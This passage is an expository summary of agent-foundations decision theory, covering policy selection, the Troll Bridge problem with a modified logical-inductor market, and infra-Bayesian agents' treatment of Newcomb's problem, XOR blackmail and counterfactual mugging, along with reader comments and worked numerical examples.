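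In the comments, one reader asks whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and immediately decide what to do about them. It couldn't, because the first market states are too crude for it to recognize a mugging. The reader also suggests that the agent could commit to ignoring the coin. That would work in this case, but the reply is that information can't be cleanly sorted into things to ignore and things to update on. The agent needs to choose a policy, which specifies how its action depends on each piece of information.

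Another reader proposes adding an earlier stage. The agent would first use P_f(f(n)) to decide how to use P_f(n), then use P_f(n) to decide how to use P_n. With f(n) = √n and n = 1,000,000, the three stages come after about 32, 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. The reply, apparently from Demski, is that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. An agent that is too updateless may give up control to entities that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

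A later commenter argues that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much too soon but leave the first decision to an even cruder market, so someone still has to decide how fast f should grow. The commenter thinks there can be no general solution, because to know in advance which information to update on, an agent must either have thought about it at length, and so already have updated, or have been lucky with its prior. Some choices of f may still work better than others for the problems agents actually meet.

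The extra stages would help if early market states estimated their own unreliability reasonably well. Policy selection already lets the agent pick a policy such as "wait, then choose again using a later state", as Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). If P_20's estimates of its own reliability were accurate enough to show that its other estimates were mostly worthless, the agent would use P_20 only to postpone the choice, and a slow f would do little harm. But logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs after a short time, including beliefs about how reliable those beliefs are.

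### The results of thinking are observations too

According to Demski, this difficulty arises because thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that works out a digit of π has learned something, just as if it had looked at a coin. If it should choose its policy before seeing the coin, it seems that it should also choose before doing the calculation. But it needs calculations to find out which policy is best.

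An agent's observations can be planned or unplanned. An observation is planned if the agent decides in advance how to react to it, as it can with the color of a ball drawn from an urn. An unplanned observation also affects what the agent does, but the agent has no policy for reacting to it. For example, when the agent compares policies, it calculates what each one is worth, how its action in one situation affects its payoff in another, and what it is likely to do by default. These results are in effect unplanned observations, because the agent would have chosen a different policy if they had come out differently.

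In Demski's design, P_n is a planned observation because the policy takes it as input. Whatever the agent learns while computing P_m is unplanned. An earlier stage could make P_m a planned observation too, but the agent would need further calculations to choose a policy for reacting to P_m, and those would be unplanned.

The agent also can't avoid the problem by planning for every possible result of its calculations. Ten yes-or-no observations give 1,024 possible situations. If the agent's action in each situation can affect its payoff in any other, it has about a million effects to estimate. Each estimate is another result to plan for, so the plan grows and requires more estimates.

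So no agent with limited computing power can be updateless about everything. It has to learn which situation it is in and how others respond to its policy, and then use what it has learned to choose a policy that it won't reconsider in each branch. UDT 1.01 is one algorithm that tries to do this. In each situation it can plan for, it gradually moves its action toward higher overall utility, using whatever its calculations have shown so far. If an agent already has some way of reacting to unplanned observations, mixing in a small amount of UDT 1.01 provably improves that way of reacting at least as much as a small amount of any other method would. The proof requires strong assumptions, though, and the algorithm doesn't work if its beliefs simply come from a logical inductor.

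Policy selection also never reconsiders its choice, even though an agent that thinks for longer might find a better policy. Demski expects that a selected policy would rarely want to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could use the market to look up what the other policy would do and then copy it. But he has no proof, and nothing guarantees that the selected policy is clever enough to do this.

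### When other agents also commit early

Committing early is an advantage against an agent that commits later. Suppose two agents play chicken in round 1,000,000, and one selects its policy after 20 steps while the other selects after 1,000. The slower agent has time to work out what the faster one has chosen. If the faster agent has committed to going straight, the slower agent's best response is to swerve, so the faster agent gets the better outcome even though it knew less when it committed.

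This gives both agents a reason to commit even earlier. If both commit after 20 steps, neither has time to compute the other's choice, and both may commit to going straight. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Each agent wants to choose a policy that accounts for everything the other might do. This is harder than choosing a single action, and the agent has less time to do it.

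Demski had been more hopeful in 2017. He suggested that an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might select the policy of cooperating slightly more often than P_n predicts the other player will. If P_n predicts cooperation 80 percent of the time, the agent might cooperate 82 percent of the time. Two such agents would push each other toward full cooperation. But this isn't an equilibrium, because a player facing this policy does better by cooperating slightly less. Demski thought the agents might hover near cooperation, but he didn't know which policies they would select.

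By 2019, he thought agents could settle into an equilibrium only by learning about one another through real or imagined repetitions of the game. He thinks even proof-based cooperation may work this way. FairBot is a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The standard method for computing what such programs do works in rounds and counts a statement as provable in one round if it was true in every earlier round. FairBot therefore acts like a player who cooperates until the opponent first defects, then never cooperates again.

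Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also allows many bad outcomes, as it does for bounded inductive agents. An agent that commits before it has learned anything about the other players can't tell which of these outcomes will result. According to one comment, if players aim for different equilibria, the best strategy depends on the opponent, so no single algorithm can be best against everyone.

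Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about empirical facts, such as how a coin landed. He no longer thinks this makes sense for mathematical facts, although he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently. He suggests that an agent could instead learn to be updateless. Its designers would stop trying to choose a policy from a fixed prior and look for a method that learns to act updatelessly in the problems where that works well. He doesn't know whether this would help agents coordinate.

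## The Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule and forced exploration both make an agent occasionally take an action that it wouldn't choose on its merits. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll punishes the agent for doing this. The agent wants to cross a river, and the troll waits at the bridge. If the agent crosses the bridge for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it; otherwise, the troll does nothing. The agent can also safely wade across. A successful bridge crossing is worth +10, wading is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10.

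In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks the story came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. What counts as a bad reason depends on the agent's design. For an agent with forced exploration, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because its exploration clause is active. For an agent that acts on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent.

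### Learning only from explosions

Suppose the agent explores in 2 percent of rounds, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. It then makes an exploratory crossing in 1 percent of rounds, and the bridge explodes on each of these crossings. If the agent starts out expecting crossing to be bad, it wades in all ordinary rounds. It sees only explosions when it crosses, so its estimate for crossing settles at −10, and it loses 0.1 a round on average by exploring. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses in all ordinary rounds and averages 9.7 a round. Its crossings yield an average of about 9.8, so it keeps crossing.

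If the pessimistic agent explores more often, it only sees more explosions. To learn that the bridge is safe in ordinary rounds, it would have to cross in one, but given its estimate, it has no reason to.

Demski doesn't count this failure as the real Troll Bridge problem, because the outcome depends on where the agent starts. The troll could make failure certain by also blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses without a record of earlier successes that justifies crossing. But then no agent could ever build up such a record, so the bridge would always explode, and Demski sees nothing wrong with an agent that avoids it.

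### The argument that stops an optimistic agent

An agent that reasons about its own program can fail even if it starts out optimistic. Suppose the agent has crossed the bridge successfully for many rounds and gives probability 1 to anything it has proved. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses this round, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose the agent has proved P before it chooses. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading.
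2. Suppose it crosses anyway. It can't have done so because crossing looked best, so its exploration clause must have been active.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, because the first three steps rely only on its own program and the troll's rule.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable. The agent finds the proof and wades from then on, except when it explores.

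(Demski's full version also has the troll blow up the bridge if the agent's axioms are inconsistent, since an agent with inconsistent beliefs might cross for other reasons.)

Once the agent finds the proof, nothing it observes will contradict P. In ordinary rounds P is true because the agent doesn't cross, and in exploratory crossings it is true because the troll blows up the bridge. At the exploration rate above, the agent's average reward falls from 9.7 a round to −0.1. Demski reports that a logical inductor with forced exploration also fails this way, possibly after a long run of successful crossings, but omits the proof for that case.

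The argument doesn't depend on how bad an explosion is. An agent that thought there was a 1 percent chance of an explosion would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the agent in Troll Bridge becomes certain of an explosion, so it would stay off the bridge even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

### The proof-based version

The proof-based agent has no exploration clause. It takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility in PA, and wades if it finds no proofs. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

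Let P now be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose PA proves P and the agent crosses. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields +10 or 0. Since crossing can't yield two different amounts, PA can prove that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also prove that it does cross, by retracing the search that led to the crossing. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if P is provable, P is true, and by Löb's theorem P is provable.

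Demski accepts that this agent should stay off the bridge, because it can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects that the agent is certain of an explosion when it should be unsure. It also reasons as though crossing could make PA inconsistent.

A commenter pointed out that the argument depends on the agent's default action, which it takes when it finds no proofs. Demski replies that one can change the troll's rule to match a different default, and that it is worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depends on its default action.

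The chicken rule doesn't help either. In the five-and-ten problem, the rule works because obeying it would disprove the spurious claim. In a version of Troll Bridge for agents with the chicken rule, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the rule makes the agent cross, which confirms the claim that crossing is bad. Dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs it blocks, which Demski considers a much more common problem than trolls.

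### Why early policy selection doesn't escape

An agent that selects its policy using an early market state can't avoid the Troll Bridge problem by making f grow slowly, though that can work in counterfactual mugging. The argument for staying off the bridge is essentially the same in every round, so any f that keeps growing eventually gives the early market enough time to find it.

For example, if the early market needs 1,000 steps and f(n) is √n, the agent stops crossing around round 1,000,000. An f that grows more slowly only postpones this.

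In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski wrote that he was fairly sure policy selection fails but hadn't checked the proof sketch in detail. The sketch assumes that, for large enough n, the early market's prices will reflect a proof that crossing is bad once the market has one. The agent then crosses only when it explores.

### A market that can resist the proof

Diffractor, a contributor to LessWrong, examined this assumption in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018). If prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably stops crossing. A standard logical inductor seems to allow the same failure because of how it limits traders' losses. Once P has a proof, a trader can't lose money by buying shares in P, so there is no limit on how many it can buy. A trader can wait for the proof, then buy enough shares to outweigh every trader betting on a safe crossing.

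Diffractor's variant limits the size of each trade to the trader's budget plus its worst-case winnings or losses so far, even when the statement has a proof. It also adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that buys shares in successful crossings whenever they get too cheap. In the utilities used here, the enforcer keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.1, while the estimate for wading stays within 0.1 of 0, so the agent crosses in every ordinary round. The enforcer pays at most 51 cents for shares that nearly always pay $1 when the agent crosses, so it tends to take money from the traders betting against it.

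This means a proof of P no longer determines the agent's behavior. If a proof appeared, the enforcer could still outweigh the traders relying on it. The agent would then cross in an ordinary round and get +10, so P would be false. The agent therefore can't establish that if P is provable, then P is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The result assumes that the enforcer doesn't start trading until the estimate for wading has settled, and that the market doesn't learn about explosions sooner than it learns about successes. Diffractor also relies on an unproved claim that a gambler making losing bets against a much richer opponent is very unlikely ever to catch up. Even under these assumptions, the agent might not cross, but a larger starting budget for the enforcer brings the probability of crossing as close to 1 as the designer likes.

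Some efficient traders can exploit the modified market, so it isn't strictly a logical inductor. Diffractor claims that it still has every property that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for their algorithm, but calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects that a real solution would somehow work without exploration.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects that this approach is unprincipled. A market that doesn't fully respect proofs leaves free money for traders. Correcting this would improve the market's beliefs by the usual standards, but it would stop the agent from crossing.

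The enforcer also makes the outcome depend on the agent's starting point again. The designer gives the enforcer a large budget knowing the bridge is safe to cross in ordinary rounds. A similar trader that bet on explosions would win its bets whenever the agent explored, and could presumably keep the agent off the bridge.

### Whether the agent is right to stay off

Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* think the proof-based agent reasons correctly. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so in effect proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should expect an explosion. An observer who knew the agent's program and saw it start to cross would draw the same conclusion.

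Demski compares the agent to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would botch the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. In the discussion, Demski conceded that this reasoning can be sensible if the player has an independent reason to think the move is poor, but it is circular if the move looks poor only because the player expects to play badly afterward.

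The proof-based agent arguably has an independent reason not to cross, because it can never prove that the bridge is safe. An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need such a proof, since it could accept a small risk of an explosion for a likely +10. This defense of not crossing is therefore much weaker for the agent that becomes certain of an explosion after many successful crossings.

### Whether it relies on the wrong counterfactual

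Another reply is that the agent should consider what crossing would cause. Instead, it works out what would be true *given that it crosses*, as an observer should, and so treats its crossing as evidence about why it crossed. Demski compares this to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory is usually taken to advise against smoking in this problem, because smoking is evidence of the lesion.

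In 2021, Demski proposed giving the agent separate counterfactual expectations that don't have to follow from what it has proved and only have to be correct about the action it actually takes. Suppose the agent's counterfactual value for crossing is +10 and P is provable. Its conditional expectation for crossing is then −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10, so it crosses because crossing looks good. The troll therefore leaves the bridge alone, which makes P false. This again blocks the step from "P is provable" to "P is true". Since the agent never proves P, its conditional expectation can stay at +10 too.

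This freedom can prevent the agent from learning in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the transparent box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if the agent will one-box. One hypothesis is that one-boxing is worth 10p dollars and two-boxing is worth 10p + 1, where p is the probability of one-boxing. The correct hypothesis is that they are worth $10 and $1. If the agent one-boxes and finds $10, the first hypothesis implies that two-boxing would have earned $11, and the agent will never observe whether that is true. A bet conditional on two-boxing would then be cancelled, but a bet on the counterfactual stays open. Traders who bet on the correct value of $1 would probably lose money, so the agent may favor two-boxing forever.

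Demski therefore wants counterfactual and conditional expectations to converge wherever the agent gets good feedback. He also argues that a bookmaker could exploit an agent if the two differ. But the agent must still be able to let them differ when it merely supposes that P is provable, or the argument for staying off the bridge applies again. He had not found a system that does both. A later commenter claimed to have a theory of counterfactuals under which the agent crosses the bridge, but had not fully formalized it and had no account of how the agent would learn.

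### Exploring on purpose

The case against forced exploration is stronger here than in Newcomb's problem. By exploring, the agent learns what happens when its exploration clause makes it cross, but it needs to know what happens when it chooses to cross. In Newcomb's problem, exploring predictably can give the agent the evidence it lacks. Predictability doesn't help here because the troll reacts to why the agent crosses, not to whether the crossing was predictable.

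An agent could instead experiment only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, as the updateless agent did with the two levers. Suppose it has T rounds, and its prior gives probability q to the bridge always holding and 1 − q to it always exploding. Crossing once, and continuing only if the bridge holds, is better than never crossing when q exceeds 1/(T + 1), the same threshold as for the levers. If q is above the threshold, the agent crosses, and because it has no exploration clause to trigger the troll, the bridge holds and it keeps crossing. If q is below the threshold, it never crosses. A troll that reacts to inconsistent axioms could still stop an agent that lets proofs about its own behavior override its prior.

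Infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, also explore to gain information. They don't need an exploration clause, so a troll that reacts only to one would leave them alone. Demski thinks it plausible that these agents and other reward learners would handle Troll Bridge, because they eventually discard hypotheses that lead to failure. But he finds it hard to construct an interesting logical version of the problem for agents that don't have to assign probability 1 to provable statements.

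Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesian agents, suggested in the same discussion that one could study the problem with infra-Bayesian modal logic, but she didn't know what would result. Neither she nor Demski claimed there that an infra-Bayesian agent provably crosses in the logical version. In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Kosoy objects more broadly to this kind of decision theory, which assumes that one can separate learning a model of the world from deciding what to do given that model.

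## Infra-Bayesian agents: putting the predictor inside a hypothesis

Kosoy's approach starts from a limit on what an agent can know about a world that contains its predictor. She developed it with Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor and built the modified market for Troll Bridge. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Kosoy and Appel, 2020) presents it as a way for agents to learn when none of their exact models of the world is right. Each of an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

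### Why a single distribution isn't enough

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first post in a 2025 sequence on the subject, explains the limit with an agent called Bob. Suppose Omega has a perfect model of Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, that model would include Omega's model of Bob, so Bob would have a perfect model of himself.

In 2021, Kosoy gave Filan two reasons why no agent can have a complete model of itself. First, an agent that could look up its own next action could then do the opposite, which would make the model wrong. Second, an agent that works with many hypotheses needs more computing power than any one of them, so none of them can contain the agent.

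Bob's exact hypotheses about a world with Omega in it are therefore all wrong, and Bayesian updating has no general guarantee when every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose Bob assumes that a sequence of flips comes from a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, he gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). But the flips come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After 15 flips, Bob gives heads a probability of 6/17, or about 0.35, and the next 16 flips are all heads. After 31 flips, he gives heads a probability of about 0.67, and the next 32 are all tails. At the end of each block he favors the wrong outcome for the next block, so his predictions never settle down.

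An agent can instead use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. The matching hypothesis is the set of *all* distributions that assign probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0. Bob could average the distributions in this set, but the average would again make definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, and he would have no reason to expect those predictions to be right.

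Formally, a hypothesis is a closed, convex set of distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For a single yes-or-no event, the set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The idea comes from imprecise probability, which economists also use, and Kosoy and Appel applied it to reinforcement learning.

### Choosing by the worst case

An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected value to maximize. For each policy π, an infra-Bayesian agent finds the environment in the set E that gives the lowest expected utility, and then it picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

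V(π) = min over μ in E of E[U | π, μ].

The agent takes the minimum over expected values, not over single outcomes. If every environment in the set gives a policy a 1 percent chance of disaster, the agent weights the disaster at 1 percent, as a Bayesian would.

Because V(π) is the worst case, the agent's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least V(π) if the true environment is in the set, even if the agent never finds out which environment it is in.

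The agent can also have a prior over several hypotheses, in which case it averages their worst cases. Suppose it gives 95 percent to an ordinary bandit problem and 5 percent to a hypothesis that permits anything at all, including a meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, every policy has the same terrible worst case. It lowers the value of all policies equally, so the agent chooses as if only the bandit problem existed. (An agent can still behave too cautiously if some actions make the worst case slightly less bad, and how much this matters depends on the prior.)

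*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to compare the two kinds of agent. Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. He can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong, or he can refuse. Bob assumes his answer has no effect on the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents and takes the bet.

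Omega, however, knows the answers and can predict what Bob would say to each question. If Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks him that one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so on average he receives

¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian agent, has the same beliefs about the answers but leaves open how Omega chooses the question. However she bets, her set of distributions includes one under which she loses 47.5 cents on average. Refusing gives her zero under every distribution, so she refuses.

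### Updating without dropping the plan

An infra-Bayesian agent can choose its whole policy in advance and follow it, like any other updateless agent. It would be useful if the agent could also work out each action as it goes along. But the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, can make the agent abandon its plan.

The following example changes one payoff in a problem by Kosoy and Appel. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them.

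- In Copy, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, the policy of always saying "tails" is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. The policy of naming the side that came up is worth 1 in Copy but 0.3 in Reverse Heads. Among policies that don't randomize, always saying "tails" has the best worst case.

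Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of ½, so Bayes' rule doesn't rule out either of them. Saying "heads" would now earn 1 in Copy and 0.1 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" would earn 0 and 1. The better worst case is to say "heads", which goes against the plan. (In Kosoy and Appel's version the 0.1 is 0, so the agent becomes indifferent between the two answers when its plan clearly favored one.)

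The agent goes wrong because it has forgotten the tails branch. In Copy, the plan had already secured a good result after tails, so the agent could accept a bad one after heads, but the plan had secured less after tails in Reverse Heads.

Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps this information by storing a measure m and an offset b for each environment. The measure is the old distribution restricted to what the agent has observed, without rescaling it to a total of 1. The offset is the expected utility from the branches that didn't happen. An option's value is the utility it brings under m, plus b. After heads, m has a total mass of ½ in both environments, while b is ½ × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

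| Update rule | Answer after heads | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for each environment | "Heads" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bayes' rule for each environment | "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Measure and offset | "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Measure and offset | "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

With the offset, the agent says "tails", and the worst cases match those it calculated before the toss.

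The size of m matters when the observation has different probabilities in different environments. If its probability was 0.5 in one environment and 0.01 in another, what the agent does now matters fifty times as much in the first. Applying Bayes' rule to each environment separately would erase that difference.

A Bayesian with a single distribution can ignore the offset, because adding the same constant to every option doesn't change their order. But in a set of distributions, the offset differs between distributions, so leaving it out can change which distribution is the worst case. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published the correct rule for this problem in 1993.

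The agent needs to know more to apply this rule than to apply Bayes' rule. Kosoy told Filan that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done in the branches that didn't happen. An agent that can't work out either of these can't compute the offset.

### The Nirvana device

A set of environments still doesn't describe a predictor, because no environment in it takes the agent's policy as input. The agent can only be uncertain about what Omega will do.

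If the agent leaves Omega's behavior completely open, it two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The worst case is then an empty opaque box, where two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing earns nothing. For the agent to one-box, the hypothesis also has to rule out wrong predictions.

Kosoy and Appel's first method includes one environment for every policy that Omega might have predicted. Each environment treats the agent as if it had that policy. If the agent ever deviates from the policy, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward. The agent chooses its policy by the worst case, and an environment that gives it infinite reward can't be the worst case, so it chooses as though Omega predicts correctly. Because Omega doesn't make mistakes, the agent will never see Nirvana, and no observation can count against the odd assumption that it exists.

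The method assumes that contradicting Omega earns the best possible reward, and it depends on the agent choosing by the worst case. An agent that chose by the best case would need the opposite assumption, that contradicting Omega earns the worst possible reward.

Infinite reward also causes trouble if the agent randomizes. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions has some chance of contradicting any fixed prediction, and even a tiny chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value. Kosoy and Appel therefore consider only policies that don't randomize, so an agent that wants a coin toss has to use a random number generator in its environment. They see this as an advantage because a hypothesis can then allow for a generator that is biased, missing or readable by Omega. In Death in Damascus, for example, the agent may not have a coin.

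They also considered a milder Nirvana that gives a reward of 1, the highest ordinary reward, in every later round. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, their post on the details, uses the infinite version but describes the milder one as mathematically cleaner and closer to learning theory. The milder version handles fewer problems.

Kosoy told Filan that Nirvana started as an ad hoc device, but she and Appel later found a better reason for it. If hypotheses may include an empty set of distributions, that set can represent an event the hypothesis rules out. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the infinite reward follows from treating a wrong prediction as impossible.

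### Recording the prediction in the state

The 2025 sequence builds this idea of impossibility into the probabilities. It measures results by a loss between 0 and 1 instead of a utility, so the worst case is now the highest expected loss.

A contribution gives each outcome a weight of at least zero, and the weights add up to at most 1. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability of a contradiction. For example, if two outcomes have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability of cases that the hypothesis rules out.

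A supracontribution is a set Θ of contributions that meets four conditions:

1. It contains the contribution that gives every outcome a weight of zero.
2. It is closed, so it includes its own limit points.
3. It is convex.
4. Removing mass from any member gives another member.

The expected loss under Θ is

E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) · L(x), summed over all outcomes x.

Missing mass adds nothing to this sum, so a contradiction counts as zero loss, the best possible result. This is in effect the milder Nirvana. The fourth condition never changes the maximum, because removing mass can only lower a sum of losses.

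To describe a Newcomb-like problem, the designer needs a rule ν that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the policy Omega predicted and the observations so far. In Newcomb's problem, ν gives probability 1 to receiving $1,000,000 if the policy is one-boxing and to receiving $1,000 if it is two-boxing.

The hypothesis then works like a Markov decision process whose state consists of the policy that Omega predicted and the observations so far. The agent sees only the latest observation and never the prediction. Each episode goes as follows.

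- **Start.** The predicted policy can be any policy, and the agent has no probabilities for which. The set contains a starting point for each possible prediction, along with all their mixtures.
- **The action fits the prediction.** The predicted policy stays the same, and ν gives the probabilities of the next observation.
- **The action contradicts the prediction.** All the probability mass on this path disappears.
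- **End.** The next episode starts with a new and equally ambiguous prediction.

If ℓ(π, π′) is the expected loss when the agent follows π and Omega has predicted π′, then the worst-case loss of π is the highest value of ℓ(π, π′) over all the policies π′ that Omega might have predicted. We can ignore mixtures of predictions because the loss under a mixture is an average, which is never higher than the largest of the losses being averaged.

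One of these values is ℓ(π, π), the agent's real expected loss against a perfect predictor, so the worst case is never lower than the real loss. A wrong prediction can make the worst case higher only if the agent suffers losses without contradicting the prediction, or contradicts it too rarely. A prediction that the agent is certain to contradict contributes a loss of zero.

### Newcomb's problem

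Let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000. Suppose the agent one-boxes. If Omega predicted one-boxing, the loss is 0. If Omega predicted two-boxing, the agent's only action contradicts the prediction, so all the mass disappears and the loss is again 0. One-boxing therefore has a worst-case loss of 0.

If the agent two-boxes and Omega predicted it, the loss is 1. If the agent two-boxes but Omega predicted one-boxing, the mass disappears and the loss is 0. The worst-case loss for two-boxing is therefore 1, so the agent one-boxes.

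The argument for two-boxing holds the contents of the boxes fixed, so it depends on a case in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one full. This hypothesis assigns zero probability to that case, and also to the case in which the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty.

### XOR blackmail

The agent contradicts a wrong prediction every time in Newcomb's problem, but it may never be able to contradict one in XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein discussed in 2015.

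The agent's house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1,000,000 in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the agent would do with a letter that demands $1,000. The letter claims that exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if this claim is true. ("XOR" is the logical operation "one or the other, but not both".)

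An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter exactly when there are no termites, which is 99 percent of the time. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets it exactly when there are termites, which is 1 percent of the time. The policy affects who gets letters but doesn't change the chance of termites.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays because, once it has the letter, paying is evidence that the house is sound and refusing is evidence of $1,000,000 in damage. An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses because paying doesn't remove termites. Causal decision theory recommends the more profitable policy here, although evidential decision theory does so in Newcomb's problem.

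Let the loss be 0 if the agent loses nothing, 0.001 if it pays $1,000, and 1 if it has termites. With correct predictions, paying has an expected loss of

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099,

and refusing has an expected loss of 0.01. In money, an agent that pays loses $990 more on average.

The infra-Bayesian agent also has to consider wrong predictions. Suppose it pays but the blackmailer predicted that it would refuse. In 99 percent of cases there are no termites and no letter, so the loss is 0. In the other 1 percent there are termites, a letter arrives, and the agent pays. This contradicts the prediction, so this 0.01 of probability mass disappears and adds no loss. The total expected loss is 0, so the worst case for paying is still 0.01099.

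Now suppose the agent refuses but the blackmailer predicted that it would pay. In 99 percent of cases a letter arrives and the agent refuses, contradicting the prediction, so the probability mass of those cases disappears. In the other 1 percent there are termites but no letter, so the agent never has to choose and doesn't contradict the prediction. The loss of 1 in those cases adds 0.01 to the total. This is no higher than the loss with a correct prediction, so the worst-case loss from refusing is 0.01, and the agent refuses.

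This policy tells the agent to refuse even when it knows from the letter that it has termites.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the best outcome is receiving $10,000 after tails, and the worst is paying $100 after heads. The 2025 sequence assigns these outcomes losses of 0 and 1, respectively, so neither paying nor receiving anything has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990.

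If the agent pays and Omega predicted this, the loss is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, for an average of 0.5. If Omega wrongly predicted a refusal, the agent contradicts the prediction by paying after heads, and half the mass disappears. After tails, Omega pays nothing and the agent cannot show that Omega was wrong, so this branch adds ½ × 0.990 = 0.495. The worst case for paying is therefore 0.5.

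If the agent refuses and Omega predicted this, it receives nothing on either side of the coin and has a loss of 0.990. If Omega wrongly predicted that it would pay, the heads branch disappears and the agent gets $10,000 after tails, so the loss is 0. The worst case for refusing is 0.990, and the agent pays. (A loss of 0.5 corresponds to the average gain of $4,950 that an ordinary prior gives for a policy of paying.)

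The three problems compare as follows.

| Problem | Agent's policy | Loss if Omega predicts correctly | Loss if Omega predicts the other policy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb | Two-box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

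In every row, the worst case equals the loss with a correct prediction, so the agent ranks the policies as an updateless agent that trusted Omega would. This fails in one version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent.

Kosoy told Filan that counterfactual mugging is also the perfect example of why the agent needs the offset. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and the agent applies Bayes' rule separately for each prediction that Omega might have made. Paying now has a loss of 1 if Omega predicted that the agent would pay and 0 otherwise. Refusing has a loss of 0 if Omega predicted payment and 0.990 otherwise. The worst-case loss is 1 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent would keep its $100.

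With the offset, the tails branch still adds a loss of 0 if Omega predicted that the agent would pay and 0.495 if Omega predicted a refusal. The heads branch counts for half. Under these two predictions, paying has a loss of 0.5 and 0.495 respectively, and refusing has a loss of 0 and 0.990. The worst cases are again 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays.

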